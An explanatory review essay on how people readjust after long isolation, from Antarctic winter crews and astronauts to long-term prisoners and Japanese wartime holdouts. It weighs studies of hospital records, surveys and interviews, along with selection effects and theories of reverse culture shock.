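# Returning home after long isolation: how people readjust, how long it takes and whether it succeeds

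## Who returns from long isolation, and what would a successful return be?

Reentry is the return to ordinary society after a long absence, and the months or years of adjustment that follow. Budd and Pearce (2026) describe a hard case in *Learning life all over again*. A man they call Evan Smith received a life sentence in New York at 23 and left prison 42 years later, dependent on a wheelchair. His relatives had died, and nobody had visited him since 1996. On the day of his release, prison staff drove him to the parole office, but the social services department where he also had to report had already closed for the day. Parole officers told him to go to a police station, which he could not reach in his wheelchair, and say that he was homeless. People from two support organisations found him clothes and a bed for the night. He spent the next day at social services without eating, fell ill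 and was in hospital for a week. He now lives in a room that he compares to another prison cell.

A returnee is anyone who has come back from long isolation, whatever the cause. Smith counts as isolated even though he spent four decades among other prisoners, because he was cut off from the society he would later have to live in. Readjustment is the process of regaining working routines, relationships and a sense of belonging at home. Space agencies study it because they are planning longer missions, and campaigners against long sentences study it because more people now come home after decades in prison. Readjustment is also a question for minds that would run much faster than ordinary human ones. One example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Such a mind could live through decades while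 a few months passed for everyone else, and would then have to deal with people who had hardly changed.

### The four groups

Most of the evidence comes from Antarctic crews, astronauts, long-term prisoners and wartime holdouts. The Antarctic crews of most interest are those who stay for a winter-over, the months when nobody can arrive or leave. Long-term prisoners have served about ten years or more, and are often lifers (people with life sentences). Holdouts are soldiers who stayed in hiding for years after their war ended, not knowing or not believing it was over. The best known are Japanese soldiers of the Second World War.

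| Group | Typical absence | Contact with home | Chosen? | Selection | Alone or in a group | Cases studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter crews | 12–15 months | Phone, video and messaging today; much less in earlier decades | Yes | Technical, medical and psychological screening | About 15–25 people at an Australian station | Over 1,100 Americans in one body of data; 383 people from the Australian programme in a questionnaire study |
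| Astronauts | About six months on a space station | Frequent, with live links to mission control | Yes | Very strict screening, then long training | Small crew | Few; little research on the return itself |
| Long-term prisoners | 20–40 years in most of the studies used here | Visits, letters and calls, which may dwindle to nothing | No | A court sends them in; parole boards, judges or grants of clemency let some out | Among other prisoners | 33 and 10 people in two interview studies |
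| Wartime holdouts | About 15–30 years | Almost none, apart from leaflets that many distrusted | Partly: orders, fear and disbelief all played a role | Military service, then survival | Small groups, sometimes alone by the end | A handful of individual life stories |

The Antarctic figures for length, contact and screening come from InPsych's *Life in the Australian Antarctic Program* (2021). As an exception, some people spent up to 535 days on the continent during the pandemic, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Epic Australian Antarctic season concludes with safe return of resupply ship*. The programme also selects people individually rather than as groups, as Nash, Leane and Norris (2022) point out in *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, so careful selection does not guarantee congenial company. The longest run of data is American and comes from Palinkas's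 *On the Ice*, which draws on more than 1,100 people who have wintered in Antarctica since 1963.

Astronauts are closely monitored, but there is limited evidence on how they cope during the return from space, according to *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, a review of research gaps for the European Space Agency (Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues, 2023). The detailed studies of released prisoners are small. Budd and Pearce, of The Sentencing Project, an American organisation that campaigns for shorter sentences, interviewed 33 people who had served between 20 and 43 years, 28 on average. *Sentencing Reform in Washington State* (Beckett and Goldberg, 2024) adds ten more people who had come home after decades in prison.

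The only evidence about holdouts comes from individual cases. Shōichi Yokoi came out of the jungle on Guam in 1972, after nearly 28 years. Hiroo Onoda held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, as did Teruo Nakamura, an indigenous Taiwanese soldier in the Japanese army, on the Indonesian island of Morotai.

These groups are hard to compare because the differences between them occur together. The people with the shortest absences also chose to go, passed a demanding selection and can telephone home. Those with the longest absences had little or no choice, and many lost touch with everyone they knew. If former prisoners readjust more slowly than polar crews, the length of the absence may be the reason, but so may several other differences, including money. An expeditioner comes home with a year's wages, while more than half of the people Budd and Pearce interviewed left prison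 without any release money.

### What a returnee may have lost

People lose some practical knowledge during long isolation. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Fresh berries and a dog to pat* reports that winterers about to go home talk about having to cook for themselves, pay for groceries and remember to lock the house. A little practice should restore these lapsed habits. But a person who went to prison in the 1990s has no old skill to revive when using a smartphone or a touchless payment terminal. The people in Budd and Pearce's study had to learn to use such technology from scratch, in middle age or later, while everyone around them took the knowledge for granted.

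Some practical obstacles can't be overcome by relearning, though. One of their interviewees was still waiting for a birth certificate five months after leaving prison. Without it, the interviewee couldn't get a Social Security card, and without the card they couldn't open a bank account and had little chance of regular work.

When somebody leaves a household, the others take over the work, and they may not want to hand it back. The Australian Antarctic Program warns returning staff that they may have to renegotiate responsibilities at home after a single year away. A woman in Budd and Pearce's study described mothers who come out of prison and try to take charge of household finances that somebody else has been running for years. Two adults can settle a division of chores in a few weeks. A parent who missed a whole childhood can build a relationship with the grown child, but it will be a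 new one. If the relatives have died, as Smith's had, readjustment has to mean finding other people.

The loss of shared values is the hardest to see. A value gap is the difference between what a returnee thinks right or important and what people at home now think. The pandemic produced a small but unusually clear one. Australians who had gone to Antarctica in late 2019 kept eating together in large groups on station, then came home to masks, limits on visitors and new norms about distance. InPsych quotes a joke among those preparing to return: "we'll be the ones that others are abusing for standing too close". Returnees can learn the required distance quickly, but they take longer to feel that a handshake is inconsiderate, because they have to accept the reasons behind the rule without having lived through the events that persuaded everyone else. The gap was far wider for a holdout, who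 had spent decades obeying orders to fight on and came home to a country whose constitution now renounced war.

The returnee's values change too. In Budd and Pearce's study, a 55-year-old New York interviewee said that the things that had mattered at 23 no longer did. Some of that change would have come with age anyway, so the absence may not have caused a gap that opened during it.

People can recover from each of these losses at a different pace, and progress in one is a poor guide to progress in the others. Someone may hold down a job within months and still have no friends, or live with a loving family and be unable to fill in an online form. Success should therefore be judged by whether returnees can run their own lives, whether they have people and a role that matter to them, and whether they can live among others despite remaining disagreements. They need not agree with their neighbours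 about right and wrong, since people who never left home don't agree with each other either. A return can also succeed in part, which is probably the usual case.

### How researchers measure success

No study measures all of this. Researchers use whatever they can count or ask about, and each method has its own blind spots.

Hospital records are the most solid of these measures and also one of the narrowest. *Health and Performance of Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1985) used records from 1965 to 1979 to follow 327 enlisted US Navy men who had wintered in Antarctica. Such records do not depend on anyone's mood or memory. But a hospital admission usually means serious illness or injury, so a man who came home, drank alone and stopped speaking to his wife would look healthy in the data unless he was admitted. The follow-up also stopped when a man left the Navy, so it missed any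 trouble in civilian life. Palinkas also tracked promotions, demotions, unauthorised absences and desertions, which come closer to everyday functioning, though only at work. A total for many years can also hide problems soon after return. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1986) tested whether the same men had a higher risk of hospital treatment in their first year back.

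Questionnaires can identify milder problems that don't lead to hospital admission. Moult, Norris and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting positive and negative change in expeditioners at 2-months and 12-months*, studied 383 people from the Australian programme, using a standard set of questions about positive and negative changes in outlook. Asking about both is useful because a person can come home more confident and more irritable. However, the answers record how people believe they have changed, not a comparison of their state before and after. Surveys at two and twelve months would also miss the difficulties of someone who felt fine at two months, struggled at six and had recovered by twelve.

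The usual official measure for former prisoners is rearrest within a fixed number of years. It matters to the public, and it covers people who would never agree to an interview. But it is a crude measure of readjustment, because it counts a lonely man who never leaves his motel room as a success if he isn't arrested. Age also distorts the figure, since people tend to commit fewer crimes as they grow older, and those who have served 30 years are rarely young. Where the statistics include breaches of parole, they partly measure the conditions of release. Budd and Pearce note that Smith, for example, would have violated his parole on the first day simply because he had nowhere to go.

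Budd and Pearce asked interviewees to imagine a ladder on which step 0 is the worst possible life for them and step 10 the best, and to say where they stood that day. They classed step 4 or lower as "suffering", steps 5 and 6 as "surviving" and step 7 or higher as "thriving". The ladder's strength is that returnees decide for themselves what a good life is, but this also means that two people on step 7 may be living in very different circumstances. Three quarters of the interviewees had been serving sentences that included life imprisonment, and someone who once expected to die in prison may give a high rating to a life that others would find hard to bear. The interviewees had also been home for anywhere from 3 to 42 months, so their ratings come from very different stages of readjustment.

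The returnee's own account can show what the other measures leave out. In Nautilus' *The Harshest Return*, a writer back in England from Antarctica remembers feeling "subtly detached" from life at home while still working and keeping appointments, so an employer would have noticed nothing wrong. But these accounts can be unreliable. *Living on the edge* (Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 24 veterans of polar expeditions and simulated space missions, cites earlier research suggesting that people seldom notice how much tiredness and isolation are affecting them. People may also see an expedition more favourably in hindsight. In *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience*, an interview study of a Bulgarian summer expedition to Antarctica, many members remembered their team as high-performing. They may have been right, but getting through something difficult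 together could also have led them to remember it that way.

### Selection effects and relative risk

Whether isolation did any harm depends on what the people returning are compared with, so even a perfect measure would not settle the question. Researchers often report the comparison as a relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in a comparison group. A value of 1 means the rates are the same.

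Comparing people who return from isolation with the general population can hide harm if the returnees were screened for good health before they left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors reject every applicant for an Antarctic winter who has a weak heart or a history of depression. Of the 200 people who go, 10 need hospital treatment in the year after they return, a rate of 5%. If the rate among ordinary people of the same age is 10%, the relative risk is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, and the winter appears to halve the danger of illness. If the rate is 4% among people who passed the same examination but stayed at home, the relative risk is 5 divided by 4, or 1.25, and the winter appears harmful. The first result is a selection effect, caused by who was chosen for the group rather than by what happened to them in Antarctica. The second also needs caution because the numbers are small,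 and with two fewer patients the relative risk would be exactly 1.

Palinkas compared the men who wintered in Antarctica with 2,396 enlisted men whom Navy psychologists and psychiatrists had judged fit to winter there but who never did. This removes much of the selection effect, but not all of it, because the Navy did not choose at random who went. The men who wintered were about a year older on average and had served longer, and they may have differed in other ways that the Navy did not record. Palinkas adjusted the hospitalization rates for age and calculated them per year of follow-up because some men stayed in the Navy longer than others.

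Selection also continues after people are first chosen. About 40% of the people on Australian stations have been on an expedition before, according to InPsych, and someone who had a miserable winter or a bad homecoming is presumably less likely to apply again. Prisoners are selected at least twice, first by the parole boards and judges who decide who gets out, and then by researchers, who have to find people willing to talk. Budd and Pearce recruited through lawyers, advocates and personal contacts, which favours people who already had support, and many of their interviewees said they had received more support than others coming out of prison. They also reached less fortunate people, such as Smith, but would probably have missed a man in his position whom no organisation had found.

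The holdouts have no comparison group, and only those who survived could return. Onoda began with three companions. One surrendered in 1950, and the other two died before Onoda came home, so nobody can say how those two would have readjusted.

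## Why can coming home be harder than going away?

People who move to a foreign country expect to find it strange, but few expect their own country to feel strange when they come back. Reverse culture shock is the distress or disorientation people feel on returning to their own society. *When You Have Lived in a Different Culture* (Altweck and Marshall, 2015) quotes an American student who had spent 11 months in England: "I expected everyone to have changed in the ways that I did". She was shocked that people at home were still doing the same things as when she left.

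Estimates of how many returnees go through something like this vary widely. Cernigoj (2025), in *Reacculturation*, reviewed 55 studies of students, employees, missionaries and others who had lived abroad, and found rates of reentry stress between 40% and 92%. The range probably reflects differences in how researchers measure stress more than differences among returnees. Few of the studies followed the same people over time. Szkudlarek (2008), in *Spinning the Web of Reentry*, had already called many accounts of reentry oversimplified and argued for studying it as a process. Even so, people who have lived abroad are the best-measured returnees, and the main explanations of why returning is hard are easiest to test on them.

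### What the main theories predict

In "The Homecomer" (1945), an essay mainly about returning soldiers, the philosopher Alfred Schuetz (often spelled Schutz) argued that coming home is hard because both the homecomer and the people at home have changed. A writer for the website Deliberately Considered, discussing the Israeli soldier Gilad Shalit's return from captivity, summarizes Schuetz's thesis as saying that the homecomer can't return to the same home he left. People who live together adjust to each other's small changes every day and barely notice them. Separation stops this, and each side keeps treating its last picture of the other as current. Unlike strangers, who know they have to learn the local rules, homecomers think they already know them, so nobody explains anything and their mistakes can look like rudeness. If Schuetz was right, a return should get harder the longer the absence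 lasts and the less the two sides hear from each other.

According to the W-curve theory, people who return home are happy at first, feel worse some weeks or months later, and then recover. The theory builds on the work of the anthropologist Kalervo Oberg, who in 1960 described how people settle into a foreign country. They are fascinated at first, then go through a crisis in which they resent the place, and then gradually recover, so a graph of their mood over time looks like a U. In 1963, John and Jeanne Gullahorn argued that the same thing happens again after the return, which adds a second U and makes a W.

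Black, Gregersen and Mendenhall, who studied employees returning from foreign postings, emphasised the importance of accurate expectations, which let people prepare. An employee who knows that their old job has gone, for example, can start looking for another before flying home. In their view, wrong expectations do harm even when they are too gloomy. A rival view is that only disappointment hurts, so someone who dreaded coming home and then found it easy would benefit from the surprise.

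The psychologist Nancy Sussman looked instead at where people feel they belong. In her model, as Altweck and Marshall summarise it, a stay abroad can leave people less sure of who they are, because they have grown more like their hosts or further from them, and they then suffer more when they return. Those who stay firmly attached to home, or who learn to switch between two sets of habits, should find it easier. So people who threw themselves into life abroad and came to feel at home there, as most exchange programmes hope they will, may have the hardest return.

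### Does mood follow a W?

Most studies of reentry survey people only once, after they have come home, so researchers can't tell whether the return upset them or they were anxious all along. A project called The Impact of Living Abroad avoided this problem by surveying 2,480 exchange students, aged 17 on average, nine times over 18 months, first before they left and last about six months after they returned. The students came from 46 countries and spent 8 to 10 months with host families in 51 countries.

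In *The Highs and Lows of a Cultural Transition*, Demes and Geeraert (2015) used the project's data to test the first half of the W. They sorted 2,015 students by how their stress during the stay changed from its level before departure. Only 4.9% followed the U-curve, with stress that rose towards the middle of the stay and then fell. Another 3.2% were most stressed on arrival and improved from there. Most students hardly changed, with 40.6% slightly more stressed than before they left and 47.2% slightly less. The remaining 4.1% felt a marked and lasting relief. The researchers had also expected a honeymoon group, whose stress would drop at first and then return to its old level, but found none. About 70% of friends who had stayed at home showed no change at all, so going abroad did unsettle people, but not in one characteristic way. In an earlier study of Belgian exchange students, *Acculturative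 Stress or Resilience?*, Geeraert and Demoulin (2013) found that stress fell on arrival, on average.

*Returning home* (Geeraert, Ward and Hanel, 2022) examined the second half of the W by comparing the students' answers from shortly before their return with their answers two weeks and six months after it.

| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | About a month before return | Two weeks after | Six months after |
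|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of fitting in at home | 5.09 (expected) | 5.19 | 5.51 |
| Positive feelings about being home | 4.15 (expected) | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Stress | 2.68 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Satisfaction with life | 5.46 | 5.36 | 5.24 |

The students found it easier to fit in as the months passed, but they also grew slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with life. These changes were small. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ, is about 1 on each scale, and stress rose by about a fifth of that over the whole period. The averages show no honeymoon or recovery. Some of the rise in stress may not be a reaction to home. About half of the students in Demes and Geeraert's analysis had been less stressed abroad than before they left, so for them a rise after coming home could simply be a return to normal.

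Černigoj, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Examination of Associations Among Coping Styles*, analysed 1,485 students from the same project and added a survey from two months after the return, when a second dip might be under way. Time since return explained only 0.05% of the variation in a student's stress over time. Earlier stress was a far better predictor, which means that many of the people who find coming home hard had found going away hard too. The standardised coefficient was 0.23 for stress before departure and 0.42 for stress during the stay. These coefficients give the change in an outcome, in standard deviations or points on its scale, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

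Students who accepted a problem or looked for something good in it also reported less stress (a coefficient of −0.18), while those who denied it or gave up reported more (0.24). Planning and taking action made no clear difference. The students described their coping and their stress in the same months, so a miserable return may also have led some of them to give up. But coping at two months also predicted, though more weakly, how stress changed by six months, which suggests that coping had at least some effect on stress.

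Repeated measurements do not support the W-curve as a general description, though some individuals may still go through it. If one student feels worst after three weeks and another after four months, their average can look flat, and nobody has yet published a study that groups returnees by their pattern of adjustment, as Demes and Geeraert did for people during their stay abroad. The surveys would also have missed a honeymoon that lasted only a few days, which would have ended before the first survey, and a recovery in the second half-year, which would have come after the last. Černigoj and colleagues cite earlier work in which reentry stress had returned to its usual level within a year.

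All of these results come from three papers on the same group of teenagers, so the papers don't independently confirm one another. An exchange organisation had prepared the students for the trip and supported them afterwards. Fewer than half completed the final survey, but students under more stress were only very slightly more likely to drop out, so the missing responses probably didn't distort the averages much.

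### Do wrong expectations do the damage?

The students predicted well how they would feel about being home. Their expectations had a correlation of 0.66 with how they felt two weeks after arriving, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.48 with how they felt at six months. On average, the return went a little better than they had expected.

To find out whether a wrong forecast did any harm, Geeraert and colleagues put expectation and experience into the same equation. Simplified, it reads:

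well-being = a + b × expectation + c × experience + curved terms

According to the accuracy view, students should benefit especially when their experience matches their expectations. That benefit would show up in the curved terms, but it did not appear in any of the eight analyses. Pleasantly surprised students were less stressed and more satisfied than disappointed ones, which the researchers count as support for the rival view that only disappointment hurts.

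The coefficients can be read more simply, though. For each extra point of positive feeling about being home, stress was 0.45 points lower, whatever the student had expected. The coefficient for expectation was close to zero throughout. So two students who felt equally good about being home were about equally stressed, even if one had looked forward to it and the other had dreaded it. Stress seems to depend on how the return goes, and little on how much it surprises the student. The link between stress and feelings about home may also be weaker than it looks, because stressed teenagers are likely to answer questions about home more gloomily.

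The evidence from employees is less clear. Geeraert and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Black in which returning employees did best at work when their expectations about the job had been met. They also fared better when general living conditions exceeded their expectations. But Black asked about these expectations after the employees had come home and knew how things had turned out. The only other quantitative study that Geeraert and colleagues found on the question had 20 participants. Disappointment does seem to be common among employees, and Szkudlarek (2010) reports in *Coming home* that more than half of those sent abroad left their companies within two years of returning. Some may have had unrealistic hopes, but others may have come back to a worse job, which more accurate expectations would not have improved.

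### Is it harder for those who fitted in abroad?

Altweck and Marshall tested Sussman's idea with an online survey of 248 people who had lived in another culture and come back. They rated how strongly they identified with each culture and how much they felt the two conflicted, and recalled their stress, anxiety and depression at the time of their return. Identification with the home culture had the strongest link to good readjustment (standardised coefficient 0.28). Greater conflict between the two cultures was linked to worse readjustment (−0.15), and identification with the foreign culture had no statistically significant link (−0.06).

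That supports half of the model. People with a firm attachment to home tended to have an easier return, but those attached to the other country did not tend to have a harder one. But the test of the second half was rather weak. Many participants had lived in several countries and had to pick the one that had affected them most, and the researchers dropped three of the ten questions about identifying with the other country because they didn't fit the rest.

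Memory is a bigger problem, because participants who had first moved abroad as adults reported having been back for an average of 13.7 years. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average age of 35 and 7.4 years abroad. But people looking back after anything like that long have good reason to feel attached to home if their return went well, so the attachment may be a result of the good return rather than its cause.

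Černigoj and colleagues cite a study by Dykhouse and Bikos that does fit Sussman's prediction. In it, students who had adapted less to the foreign culture had less stress when they came back, possibly because they had changed less and so had less to undo. Overall, the evidence gives people abroad no strong reason to hold back from fitting in, and feeling torn between two places looks like the greater risk.

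### Does it matter how much each side has changed?

Returnees do seem to see their home culture differently. In *Reentry Issues Upon Returning From Study Abroad Programs* (2010), a survey of 669 American college students, those who had studied abroad scored higher on a scale of reentry shock that reflected scepticism towards American culture. This could be a selection effect, since students who already have doubts about their own country may be keener to leave it for a while.

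People at home can make returning harder by rejecting what the returnee learned abroad. Szkudlarek describes a "xenophobic response" to foreign knowledge and suggests that returning employees might hide where they learned something so that colleagues will listen. A similar but weaker pattern appears among the exchange students. Černigoj and colleagues found slightly more stress in those who returned to more ethnically uniform countries, and in those from countries that put more weight on tradition and family duty. But such features of the home country together explained less than half of one percent of the differences in stress.

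Schuetz's reasoning also implies that longer absences should do more harm, but Altweck and Marshall's survey of sojourners found that neither the number of years abroad nor the perceived difference between the two cultures predicted readjustment. This is only weak evidence against Schuetz, because people abroad and people at home can now call, follow the same news and visit, which lets them keep their pictures of each other up to date. Hall, in *Homecoming*, a study based largely on interviews, treats even short visits as homecomings, and each visit is a chance to notice changes while they are still small.

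### When there was no second society

Most isolated people have few or no chances to update their picture of home, so Schuetz's explanation should fit them better than it fits exchange students. When a prisoner serving life stops getting visitors, they and their family can no longer update their pictures of each other. People who spend ten years in another country also keep using everyday skills, such as renting a home, dealing with a bank and talking to strangers, while people who spend ten years in a cell or a jungle do not. Altweck and Marshall's finding that years away made no difference is therefore a poor guide to the effects of decades of isolation.

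Among the students, the closest to an isolated group were the 128 young Germans surveyed by post for *Alien at home* (2015). They had spent six months on an educational voyage, mostly at sea, with stops in Cuba and Costa Rica. All four groups of voyagers showed signs of "expedition reverse culture shock", and their answers followed a U-shaped curve that turned after about eight months at home. If that is right, surveys that end at six months would miss the recovery. But fewer than half of the voyagers replied, and the groups had been home for different lengths of time when they did, so the curve may reflect differences between groups as much as changes within a person.

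The exchange students could predict how their return would go because they had been away for less than a year, had news from home and had an organisation to prepare them. A holdout had nothing comparable. More accurate information would still help isolated people prepare, for instance by giving them time to find housing or learn to use a phone. Judging by the students, though, more accurate expectations will do little for people whose return goes badly.

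Sussman's model is the hardest to apply to isolation. People can grow attached to the habits of an Antarctic crew or a prison wing, but neither is a complete society that competes with home for their loyalty. Isolated people would therefore seem likely to return more easily than people who have lived in another society, and a holdout who never stopped identifying with his country most easily of all. But an exchange student who identifies strongly with home is attached to a country that still exists more or less as it was. After decades of isolation, a person may be attached to the country as it was when they left, much as some migrants keep the values of a homeland that has since changed. Strong identification with home could then make the value gap harder to close.

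## How do Antarctic crews fare after they return?

Even one winter in Antarctica can leave people disoriented when they come home. Natani and Shurley wrote in 1974 that rejoining the larger society could be very stressful. According to Palinkas, who worked at the US Navy's health research centre in San Diego, D. M. Oliver's 1979 dissertation on one winter crew found that adjustment problems and "culture shock" were common after the return. Palinkas wanted to know whether this stress did lasting harm.

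### Fifteen years of hospital stays

Palinkas followed 327 Navy men who had wintered at small American stations between 1963 and 1974. From 1965 to 1979 they had 156 first hospital stays, or 7.4 per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The rate was 9.3 among the 2,396 men whom the Navy had accepted for a winter but who never went. The relative risk was therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.66 to 0.92. The interval excludes 1, which would mean equal rates, so chance cannot easily explain the difference, and the men who wintered do seem to have gone to hospital less often.

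The difference was clearest for tumours, hormonal and metabolic diseases, and diseases of the muscles and bones. But the winterers had only 2, 3 and 10 hospital stays for these, and Palinkas compared sixteen kinds of diagnosis, so one or more of the three differences could be due to chance. For mental disorders, the relative risk was 0.64, but this was based on ten stays and the confidence interval included 1. The men's careers did not suffer noticeably either. The Navy promoted 62% of the winterers and 58% of the others. Eight winterers (2.4%) were absent without leave, compared with 1.2% of the others, and two deserted, but these differences could also be due to chance.

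In the second follow-up, Palinkas split the period into half-years to check the first year at home separately, counting from the day the Navy assessed each man. The Navy usually assessed the men in April. They left in September at the earliest, and the winter ended in October of the following year. The expected numbers below are what the winterers would have had at the other group's rate, calculated from Palinkas's figures and rounded.

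| Months since assessment | Where the winterers were | Their first hospital stays | Expected stays | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Mostly still at home | 3 | 10 | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.62) |
| 6–12 | First months in Antarctica | 4 | 10 | 0.40 (0.00 to 0.80) |
| 12–18 | Antarctic winter | 9 | 14 | 0.65 (0.20 to 1.10) |
| 18–24 | First half-year after the winter | 12 | 14 | 0.86 (0.34 to 1.38) |
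| 24–30 | Second half-year after the winter | 14 | 10 | 1.43 (0.60 to 2.26) |
| 30–180 | Later years | 114 | 139 | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.97) |

The men's relative risk of hospitalization rose steadily and peaked about nine months after the end of the winter, but this may not be a delayed reaction to coming home. The peak amounts to about four extra hospital stays, and part of it arises because the comparison group's rate happened to fall in that half-year. If that rate had stayed where it was six months earlier, the relative risk would have been about 1.1. Over the whole first year after the winter, the men had 26 first stays, where about 24 would be expected. In the three half-years after the peak, the relative risk was 0.77, 1.00 and 0.69.

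Palinkas concluded that the winter posed no short-term or long-term threat to health. The long-term figures support this fairly well, but the short-term figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Their interval extends to 2.26, so they don't rule out a doubling of the risk nine months after the winter.

### Were the winterers healthier before they left?

The first figure in the table is the most revealing because it covers the half-year after the assessment, when most of the men had not yet left. Their rate of hospital stays was already less than a third of the other group's. The figure rests on only three stays, and its confidence interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a relative risk and a sign that the method was rough for such small counts. Still, it suggests that the two groups differed from the outset, since a winter in Antarctica could not have protected men before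 it started.

Palinkas considered two explanations. The Navy may have sent the healthiest of the men it had found acceptable, although the two groups did not differ on any of the personality measures used in the assessment. Or adapting to isolation may be good for people's health, and the men may have begun adapting as soon as they learned they were going. The second idea could account for the low rate in later years, but anticipation alone seems unlikely to have kept so many men out of hospital.

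The way the study defined its groups could also produce the gap. A man who fell seriously ill between the assessment and the departure would probably have lost his place, and his hospital stay would then have counted toward the comparison group. This would make the winterers look unusually healthy before they left, even if their health was ordinary.

The winterers' advantage is smaller when measured only from the end of the winter. Over the fifteen years they had about 41 fewer first stays than expected, but 18 of that difference arose before the winter ended. After that they had 140 first stays, compared with about 163 expected, a relative risk of roughly 0.86.

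Other differences between the groups may explain some of the remaining gap. The comparison group included more recruits and apprentices (4.3% against 0.3%), and Palinkas had too few cases to adjust for occupation. But the winterers had less schooling, which was associated with more illness in other Navy studies. The winter could have had a lasting benefit, but the records give no particular reason to prefer that explanation to selection. They do make serious, lasting physical harm unlikely, at least for men like these.

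### What hospital records leave out

The study covered only enlisted men, not the officers and civilian scientists who wintered with them. Follow-up averaged about six years per man and ended when he left the Navy. For 69% of the winterers, the last change in their service record was a release to inactive duty.

Hospital records also leave out problems that never lead to an admission, and surveys and interviews find more of these. Van Puyvelde and colleagues cite a later study by Palinkas and others in which 12.5% of Antarctic personnel met the criteria for a mental disorder after deployment. In the Navy study, the 327 men had only ten first hospital stays for mental disorders in the whole follow-up. The two figures come from different groups and can't be compared directly, but the gap suggests that hospital records can miss many cases.

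The 12.5% may not reflect the effects of returning, because people who are unwell just after a winter may have become unwell during it. Most problems also seem to be milder than those counted in that figure. Norris, Paton and Ayton write in *Future directions in Antarctic psychology research* (2010) that most expeditioners report positive outcomes despite temporary difficulties, many of which are too mild for a diagnosis. They also note that research had concentrated on the time in Antarctica.

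### Does a harder winter lead to a harder return?

If isolation in an extreme place does lasting damage, the people who endured the worst conditions should come home in the worst state. *Long-Term Effects of Environment on Health and Performance of Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1985) tested this by comparing the same 327 men, who had wintered at six very different stations. Palmer, on the coast of the Antarctic Peninsula, has a climate like that of Nome, Alaska. Plateau Station was almost 12,000 feet above sea level and recorded a temperature of −116°F (−82°C). Comparing winterers with one another also reduces the "healthy worker effect", in which working people tend to be healthier than others because illness keeps people out of jobs.

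Men from the two mildest stations had 9.5 first hospital stays per 100 person-years, compared with 7.2 for stations of moderate severity and 7.7 for the two harshest. These differences could easily be chance, but they give no sign that harsher stations did more harm. *Effects of Physical and Social Environments on the Health and Well-Being* (1991), a later analysis of 358 Navy winterers, unexpectedly found that men at larger stations and in harsher surroundings had significantly fewer symptoms of the "winter-over syndrome", a cluster of problems such as poor sleep, irritability and low mood, and fewer first hospital admissions later on. The Navy may have sent its most capable men to the most difficult posts, or demanding conditions may make a crew more cohesive. Neither study shows what a longer absence would do, because the stations differed much more in cold, altitude and size than in length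 of stay.

The Australian evidence is closer to what most people would call readjustment. Moult and colleagues surveyed 383 expeditioners (277 men and 106 women) who had worked in the Australian programme between 2005 and 2010, asking about changes for better or worse. Circumstances before departure and after the return predicted both kinds of change, but experiences in Antarctica did not predict either kind at two or twelve months after the return.

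Everyone in the study had gone to Antarctica, so it could only compare one person's stay with another's. If every stay changed people by about the same amount, differences between stays would predict nothing, even if the change were large. The result therefore doesn't show that going to Antarctica leaves people unchanged. It does count against the idea that returnees struggle mainly because of a bad season, and it matches the pattern among exchange students, whose stress before departure helped to predict their stress after the return.

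The situation at home also matters. The predictors differed between people with and without a partner, perhaps because a partnered expeditioner has to rejoin a household while a single one may have to rebuild a social life. *Breaking the ice* (2010), a University of Tasmania thesis, also studied partners, from before departure through a year of reintegration. The journey home may matter too. Norris, Ayton and Paton found that two months after returning, people who had flown home were more distressed than those who had sailed.

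### Do people grow from the experience?

Many returnees say Antarctica changed them for the better. InPsych reports that Australian expeditioners often describe greater self-confidence, patience and tolerance, and a broader view of the world. Researchers call this post-expedition growth, by analogy with the growth some people describe after trauma.

Blight and Norris (2018) surveyed 225 expeditioners online about their psychological growth for *Positive psychological outcomes following Antarctic deployment*. Participants reported the most growth in personal strength and the least in spiritual and existential matters, and the researchers concluded that Antarctic work has lasting benefits. Nicoll (2021) examined five forms of growth in returned expeditioners: new opportunities, relations with others, personal strength, spiritual change and appreciation of life.

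The order of the benefits in the first survey makes sense, because someone who has repaired a generator in the dark at −30°C has recently seen that they can cope, while nothing about the job requires a change of faith. But both studies relied on people's memory of how they had changed, and neither measured them before the expedition. People who value their time in Antarctica may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. Neither study compared the participants with similar people who stayed at home, so nobody can say how much confidence they would have gained anyway from another year of work and life.

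Kokun and Bakhmutova (2024), in *Salutogenic outcomes and their personality predictors in participants of year-long Antarctic expeditions* ("salutogenic" means promoting health), examined which personality traits go with positive outcomes. If such traits matter, a programme that selects stable and flexible people will have many satisfied returnees, but people without those traits may not benefit as much.

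Measurements taken before and after a winter don't rely on returnees' memories. *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine* found that individual winterers at the Ukrainian station Akademik Vernadsky tended to become less open after a long expedition, and that some showed signs of euphoria. The loss of openness seems to conflict with the broader outlook that returnees describe, but both could be true of the same person, who might come home with more respect for other ways of living and less patience for talking to strangers. The euphoria resembles the honeymoon period that the W-curve predicts, which the surveys of exchange students were too widely spaced to rule out. However, the paper describes its results as preliminary, and the changes would need to be compared with those in people who stayed at home before they could be attributed to Antarctica.

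### The first months at home

The earliest difficulties are often physical. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's guide for departing staff, some returnees feel overwhelmed by smells and crowds. Months with few colours, few smells and the same faces may leave the senses unusually responsive to places such as supermarkets and railway stations. Van Puyvelde and colleagues interviewed 24 veterans of polar and simulated space missions. Fourteen described changes in their vision, and some had craved the colour green and the smell of plants.

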